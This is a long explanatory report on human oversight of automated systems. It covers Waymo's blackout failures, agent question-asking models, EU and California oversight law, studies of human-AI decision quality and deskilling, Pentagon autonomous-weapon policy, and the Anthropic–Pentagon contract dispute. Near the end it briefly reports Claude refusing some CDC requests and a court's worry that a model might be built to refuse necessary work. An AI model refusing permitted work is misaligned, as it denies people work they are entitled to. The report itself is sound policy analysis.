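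Having enough staff for the daily average doesn't protect against an hour in which every car runs into the same problem, even if the day's total number of requests is modest. If each of the 7,000 junctions had required a 30-second answer, and the requests had come evenly over eleven hours, five or six people could have handled them. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long its answers took, so nobody outside the company can say how many staff would have been enough.

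Under the cost rule for review, the time a car spends waiting for an answer counts against asking, which is why asking was sensible at noon and harmful by evening. If the answer comes in seconds, even a slight chance of preventing a crash justifies the check. But the same question about a similar traffic light may not be worth asking when the car has to stand in a junction for many minutes in front of an ambulance.

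### Asking when human attention is scarce

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a similar problem for software agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

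Suppose an agent has asked its question, has no other work left, and finds the person unavailable. It should search again if

q × (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time for an answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the person is available in a given period. In one of their examples, w and η are 1, c is 0.1 and a is 0.5, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3%. If the person is available only 5% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. An agent that can rarely reach the person should therefore keep trying to solve the problem itself even when each search is much less likely to succeed.

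For a robotaxi, searching could mean watching how other drivers take turns at a junction. But the model assumes that a successful search always gives the right answer, and a car can wrongly decide that the junction is clear. So the formula justifies watching for longer, but not driving on with less certainty.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. A car could likewise send its question as it approaches a traffic light that is out, and withdraw it if the junction turns out to be easy. Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

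They also prove that scoring each question separately can't always identify the best one to answer first. In their example, one agent has an urgent task but will probably find the answer alone, while a second has a less urgent task but probably won't. If these are the only two, the person should help the urgent one first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should start with the second, which lowers the expected loss from 7.65 to 7.36. The first agent will probably solve its own problem in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third.

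Stanford CIS, Stanford University's centre for internet law, noted in a comment that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require freeing particular cars first. Remote staff who handle each car separately would have trouble doing that.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask a human. They tested it on invented tasks and on AI agents that handled purchases, not on vehicles.

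In the model, each agent's missing information is also unrelated to the others', but in a power cut it is nearly the same for all of them. One person who confirms that a district has no power could answer hundreds of questions at once. Waymo's main correction is that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, so staff can react before the queue grows.

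### Who decided when the cars should ask

Waymo wrote the confirmation rule itself. It says it adopted the rule out of caution during its early deployment, and after the power cut it began changing the rule through a fleet-wide software update. Waymo mentions no regulator's approval for either step. Changing the rule this way is fast, which helps in an emergency, but it means that Waymo alone decided how much risk of blocking a street to accept to lower the risk of a crash.

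The state had more power over the service than over this rule. The DMV had approved a larger area for Waymo in Northern California a month before the power cut, according to a map filed with the CPUC. The DMV can suspend or narrow a permit, as it later did for freeways. Its April 2026 rules, which it is phasing in, set standards for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. It can also limit the size of a fleet, which would matter if a company had more cars than its staff could help.

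San Francisco doesn't issue the permits, and SFCTA describes its role as providing input to state and federal regulators. On the evening of the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie therefore had to phone Waymo and ask it to take the cars off the streets. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025) suggests that this call may be why the company did so, while Waymo attributes the decision to road conditions.

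City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. The company apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The supply of remote assistants had not kept up with demand in December, but Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, said that the company analyses demand and can increase the supply accordingly, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports.

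The April rules give the city one direct power. Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This would have helped the firefighters, as long as the cars could still move. A car waiting for a remote assistant's permission to cross a junction may not be able to leave.

Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. Koopman disagrees, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could cut power and block roads over a much larger area. The state could ask for such proof without waiting for a disaster. A company could send its remote staff twenty times the usual number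 of simulated requests and report how long the cars would have waited. The DMV could then limit the fleet to the number of cars the staff can help.

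## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight for many uses of AI, from sorting job applications to reading medical scans. For most of these uses, the Act doesn't say how much a system may do alone. It relies on a competent person who can step in, so its protection depends heavily on whether such people improve decisions. Researchers have studied this in experiments and in real workplaces.

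### What providers and deployers must do

The Act treats some AI systems as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, marking exams, scoring borrowers or controlling borders. It treats others as high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check. AI that reads mammograms usually falls into this second group. Most coding agents fall into neither. The Act leaves robotaxis largely to vehicle-safety law and doesn't apply to military systems.

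According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
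- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A person on the loop can do all of this. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so oversight must match whatever level of autonomy the system has.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but the gain is smaller if the same blurred photograph misleads both. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate, although a false match can do more harm in their work than almost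 anywhere else.

The deployer's duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that even correct use creates a serious risk.
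- It must tell workers before it uses such a system on them, and tell other people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Beyond that, deployers may organise their staff as they like.

This division makes sense for most duties, since the provider knows the software and the deployer knows the workplace, but it works less well for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on the provider, even though the context in which people use a system also causes the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the deployer can give the reviewer enough time to heed it. The duty to keep people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer who knows about the bias may still accept a wrong answer at the end of a long shift.

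Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

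Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches would be a stricter test than checking the reviewer's training and authority. The testers in Anthropic's study had full power to reject every dangerous command, but they stopped only 13.6% of them. A regulator could ask deployers to plant known errors among real cases. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted errors, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that their miss rate for errors of that kind is below about 10%.

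Planted errors still wouldn't reveal a pattern that is visible only across many cases. If a hiring tool rejects slightly too many women, each rejection may look reasonable by itself. Gaube and colleagues therefore want someone to monitor results across many decisions, in addition to the person who reviews individual ones.

### A later start

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The duties for high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for products on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

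Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. In November 2027, a company could buy a tool that ranks job applicants and then use it for years without having to meet Article 14 or Article 26. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed.

The amendment weakened some duties as well. Companies no longer have to ensure that all their staff who work with AI know enough about it, only to support their learning. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit how Article 14 applies to those products. The AI in a medical device may therefore eventually come under different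 oversight rules from the AI in a recruitment tool. There is no enforcement record to show how the oversight duty works in practice.

### When a score counts as a decision

An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to explain their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

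Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm" on whatever the computer recommends. The guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a different way around the rule in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and wanted it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how much weight each had. It added that its customers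 made the actual decisions.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The CJEU worried that if producing the score didn't count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the result. SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

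The ruling left the German court to check whether German law authorised credit scores with adequate safeguards, rather than banning them. It set no percentage for "strongly", but the CJEU looked at how much the score determines the outcome. Article 22 can therefore apply to a bank that follows the score in 99% of cases, even if its staff consider each case carefully.

The amendment to the AI Act doesn't change Article 22, but a separate Commission proposal would. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be treated as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states left this change out.

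### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if that person is unable to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* overstated the Act by describing it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

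The California law covers fewer decisions than Article 22, since it doesn't apply to loans or even to hiring, but it gives the reviewer a more definite task. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software that reads timecards flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds in her personnel file that she is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag against her.

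The example also shows a weakness in the law, which lets the reviewer corroborate the result with either the data the software used or other relevant information. Timecards would only confirm that the employee was absent, so the reviewer has to look in her file to find the mistake. Doctors in Utah's prescription pilot have a similar problem when they check a renewal using only what the AI has gathered.

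The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to define it, as European courts will with "strongly". An employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire someone must afterwards tell them so in writing, and state that a person corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. An employer that denies relying primarily on the software avoids these duties, and a worker who never receives a notice may have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

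### Does a person improve the decision?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, since a person is supposedly in control, and by shifting the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

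Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. Article 14 requires the means of oversight but not this kind of proof. Green's proposal is difficult to meet because good evidence about overseers often comes only from real use, so an agency would need something like a pilot in which the algorithm's output doesn't yet affect anyone. Officials who decide without an algorithm don't have to meet this standard either, even though some of them decide badly.

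The broadest evidence on Green's first argument is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing experiments. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

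| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People therefore usually did better with AI than without it, but often no better than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In one on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI 90%. People who know a subject well are probably better at judging when to trust the AI.

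The type of task mattered too. On decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. On creative tasks, such as writing a text, they did somewhat better on average, but the gain could be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks. Most of the AI Act's high-risk uses involve decisions.

In the experiments, adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than the person, which is also where a deployer has the most reason to automate. But these results don't refute Article 14. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's advice and decided every case. Few tested someone who watches a system and stops it when it fails. An average over ordinary cases also gives little weight to the rare disasters for which people want a stop button. And a deployer doesn't always know whether the AI is better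 than its staff, especially when the system is used in a new country or on a new group of applicants.

### People who overruled the machine

Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval if they don't want to investigate a report with one of the highest scores.

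For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers did change their decisions in response to the tool. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong, and even where overruling a score required the supervisor's approval.

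They could do this because they had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history themselves. The study is limited because a "wrong" score was one that differed from the tool's intended score, which doesn't show whether the child was actually in danger. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that people automatically accept whatever a computer tells them.

In a later study of the same hotline, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions and found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

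Virginia's judges also departed from their tool, with less obvious benefit. In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges a risk score at sentencing, aiming to keep the lowest-risk 25% of eligible nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change and between defendants just above and just below the recommended cutoff. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. However, the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

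This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, which gave them higher scores, but many judges consider young people less to blame for what they do. Their leniency made the tool less useful for preventing crime, but it was a reasonable correction if sentences should also reflect how much punishment someone deserves, which the score was never designed to measure.

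The hotline workers overruled their tool because they had facts it lacked, and the judges overruled theirs because they had a goal it didn't account for. A deployer who only counts overrides can't tell which reason applied or whether a high number is good or bad. To find out, the deployer would have to record the reasons for overrides and later check the factual ones against what happened.

### Overseers who lose their skills

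Even a reviewer who starts out well may get worse with practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues mainly compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. The centres' 19 endoscopists had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

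| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so finding fewer of them is a bad sign. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

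Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table shows that doctors using the AI found fewer adenomas than doctors had found before it was introduced. Either they had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something else lowered detection whether or not doctors used the AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, though doctors may become less careful before they become less skilled.

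The result still matters for a deployer who relies on people to take over when a system fails. If the AI had broken down, these centres would have had to rely on the 22.4% rate, not the 28.4% they might have measured before buying the system.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents has a similar effect. Someone who lets an agent do the work has fewer chances to look for evidence or weigh alternatives. They gradually lose the skill and their sense of what is going on, and start relying on shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as correct. Their careless approvals may then help train the next version of the agent. Newcomers are especially at risk, because they may never learn the work well enough to judge it. The paper adds that experienced people also rely on agents too much just outside their speciality, for example when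 programming in an unfamiliar language.

Many of the paper's remedies make the reviewer think before seeing the agent's answer, or keep them in practice:

- Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At important moments, the software asks what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent finishes a meaningful piece of work and presents it as a whole, so that people don't have to approve it in fragments.
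- Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Employers schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and split long shifts.
- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving, and who has no target for how much to approve.

Unassisted practice adds little to the cost of review. In the earlier example, a review cost $2 and unreviewed errors cost an average of $10 per action. If that $2 is all staff time and reviewers spend a tenth of their hours on unassisted work, each review costs about $2.22. The practice pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by just over two percentage points.

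The paper also suggests monitoring reviewers, for instance by checking whether they spend more time on more complex work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use this data to judge staff performance, and that reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before clicking. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as they happen. They also reject the view that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can make people trust an answer too much, and do nothing about fatigue. They answer those who expect well-aligned AI to make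 oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated such a system.

These are reasonable replies, but the case for skill loss among people who oversee agents rests mostly on evidence from other kinds of automation, self-reports and short studies. The paper is a position paper and doesn't test its remedies. An employer could test them by having half its reviewers work without AI one day a week, then after six months having both halves check work with the same planted errors.

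### What accuracy studies leave out

Even if a bank's AI is more accurate alone than with a loan officer, there may be reasons to want the officer. Someone has to answer for a wrong refusal, and an applicant needs someone who can listen to her side and change the result. She may also feel that a machine alone shouldn't decide something important about her life. Lawyers and philosophers discuss these reasons as accountability, contestability and dignity. Experiments like those in the meta-analysis count correct answers, so they can't show whether a person serves any of the three.

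When the GDPR allows an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, it gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. To contest a decision, people need to know how it was made. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated procedure used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

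Dignity is harder to define. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have comparable characteristics and predicting that she will behave as they did. The prediction may be accurate for the group, yet she may reasonably want someone to consider her own circumstances. The Virginia judges who went easier on young defendants were doing roughly this, though it made their decisions somewhat less accurate as predictions.

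A person with only a nominal role achieves none of it. A clerk who has three seconds per case and no authority can't explain or change a decision, so the applicant is no better off than with the machine alone, and may be worse off if she believes that someone considered her case. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. Such arrangements give the organisation someone to blame but provide little accountability.

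A person can also serve these purposes without approving every decision. A bank with 10,000 applications and 500 hours of staff time could spend three minutes on each application, or let the AI decide and spend an hour on each of 500 appeals. If the AI refused 3,000 applicants, one in six of them could have a full hearing. A three-minute check will mostly reach the same conclusion as the AI's score, but an hour is long enough to read documents that the AI never saw.

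People appeal only if they know about the decision, understand that they can challenge it and have the energy to do so. Appeals therefore depend heavily on the duties to tell people about automated decisions. A bank should also check a random sample of uncontested cases, partly because nobody appeals against a loan that they should not have received.

The timing of the human check also matters. Loan applicants can usually wait a few weeks for someone to review a refusal, even if the delay harms them. A person whom the police arrest because of a false face match can't get back the hours spent in custody, so a human has to check the match before the police act on it.

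## Autonomous weapons: the dispute over who sets the limit

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with how much a weapon may do without a person. Armed forces therefore mostly set their own limits, within the general laws of war. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep its own limit in its contracts with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal and defence business.

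### The Pentagon's rule

The department's rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons with a person on the loop, meaning an operator who watches the weapon and can override it. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target and the weapon only steers itself there, as many homing missiles do.

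The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions, according to the department's summary of the 2023 version.

The Arms Control Association points out that neither version of the directive explains what "appropriate" means. The United States told the UN weapons talks in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. But without a fixed level, the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Officers who disagree about whether a drone may spend an hour searching a town for targets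 can't settle the question by reading the directive.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts several kinds from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

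The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines, although mines detonate without an operator selecting the target. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

Once a weapon has passed review, commanders decide where to use it, for how long and against what. They must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement for the operation. The directive therefore lets commanders decide much of the weapon's level of autonomy.

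An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, called the 2023 update to the directive "a clarification, not a major change". The Department of Defense website still carries the 2023 text, so the directive doesn't seem to have changed in 2026, but its effect may have. The directive requires AI weapons to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that reinterpreted "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the same memo, he told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

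### Patriot crews in 2003

Even people with full authority to hold fire may exercise little judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot batteries, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

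Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the battery didn't have its full communications equipment, which made it harder to check with anyone else.

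In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its own review of Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people can't examine every target in time. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

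When friendly flights so far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate system produces a high proportion of false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken only one in 4,500 friendly flights for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms, as many as there were missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong half the time.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted better ways to identify friendly aircraft. Better identification matters at least as much, because a more attentive crew with the same faulty information on its screen might still have fired.

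### Why there is so little evidence from combat

The Patriot reviews remain some of the best public evidence on an automated weapon in combat. They exist mainly because the victims were allies, so the armed forces knew which aircraft they had lost and had strong reasons to find out why. When a weapon kills a civilian on the other side, often nobody with access to its records investigates.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in those attacks or killed anyone, though news stories described their use as the first time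 an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The same drone can work with or without an operator, so even examining the wreckage may not show whether a person was in control.

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance had raised hit rates from around 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already chosen, not how often a drone that chose its own target would attack the wrong person.

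To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one autonomous attack in 1,000 hits a civilian by mistake, an army would need about 3,000 attacks without such a mistake. Investigators would have to establish who was hit each time, often in territory that the enemy holds. The enemy also changes its camouflage and jamming as soon as it learns how the weapon works, so old results quickly lose their value. Armies have good military reasons to keep test results secret, but secrecy leaves the public relying on the claims of manufacturers and governments.

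### What Anthropic and the Pentagon asked for

The dispute over Claude concerned an AI model that could become part of such weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or stop a forbidden use.

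In autumn 2025, the two sides began negotiating over a new military AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

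The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mostly about who should have the final say over future uses, not about a weapon the department was ready to deploy.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on military systems through their suppliers. Or he might instead treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

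Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

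### Two courts, two answers

Because the government had relied on two different laws, Anthropic brought two cases.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

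In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The department's written justification was a four-page memo written after both announcements of 27 February. In it, the department warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company has no access to a model once the department has installed it. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

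The majority in Washington considered a different risk. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and the judges held that the department could reasonably fear the company might design Claude to refuse work the military considers necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what the company does, not why it does it.

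The two views of the technology are compatible, because a company that can't reach an installed model could still build a refusal into the next one. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. But the department and its contractors test each new model before they use it, so they would have a chance to discover such refusals first. The San Francisco record contains no explanation of why that testing wouldn't be enough.

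On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

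The court had announced no decision by late November 2026, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### Command authority and the developer's knowledge

The best argument for letting the government set the limit is that it answers to voters. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company for setting a bad limit on the armed forces. If every supplier set its own rules, a commander who depended on ten suppliers would have to follow ten sets of rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty a supplier of critical AI creates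 by reserving control over lawful uses.

Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department phone them in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. The Patriot crew had only a minute, which casts doubt on whether this would work. But the proposal was an offer made in a negotiation, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

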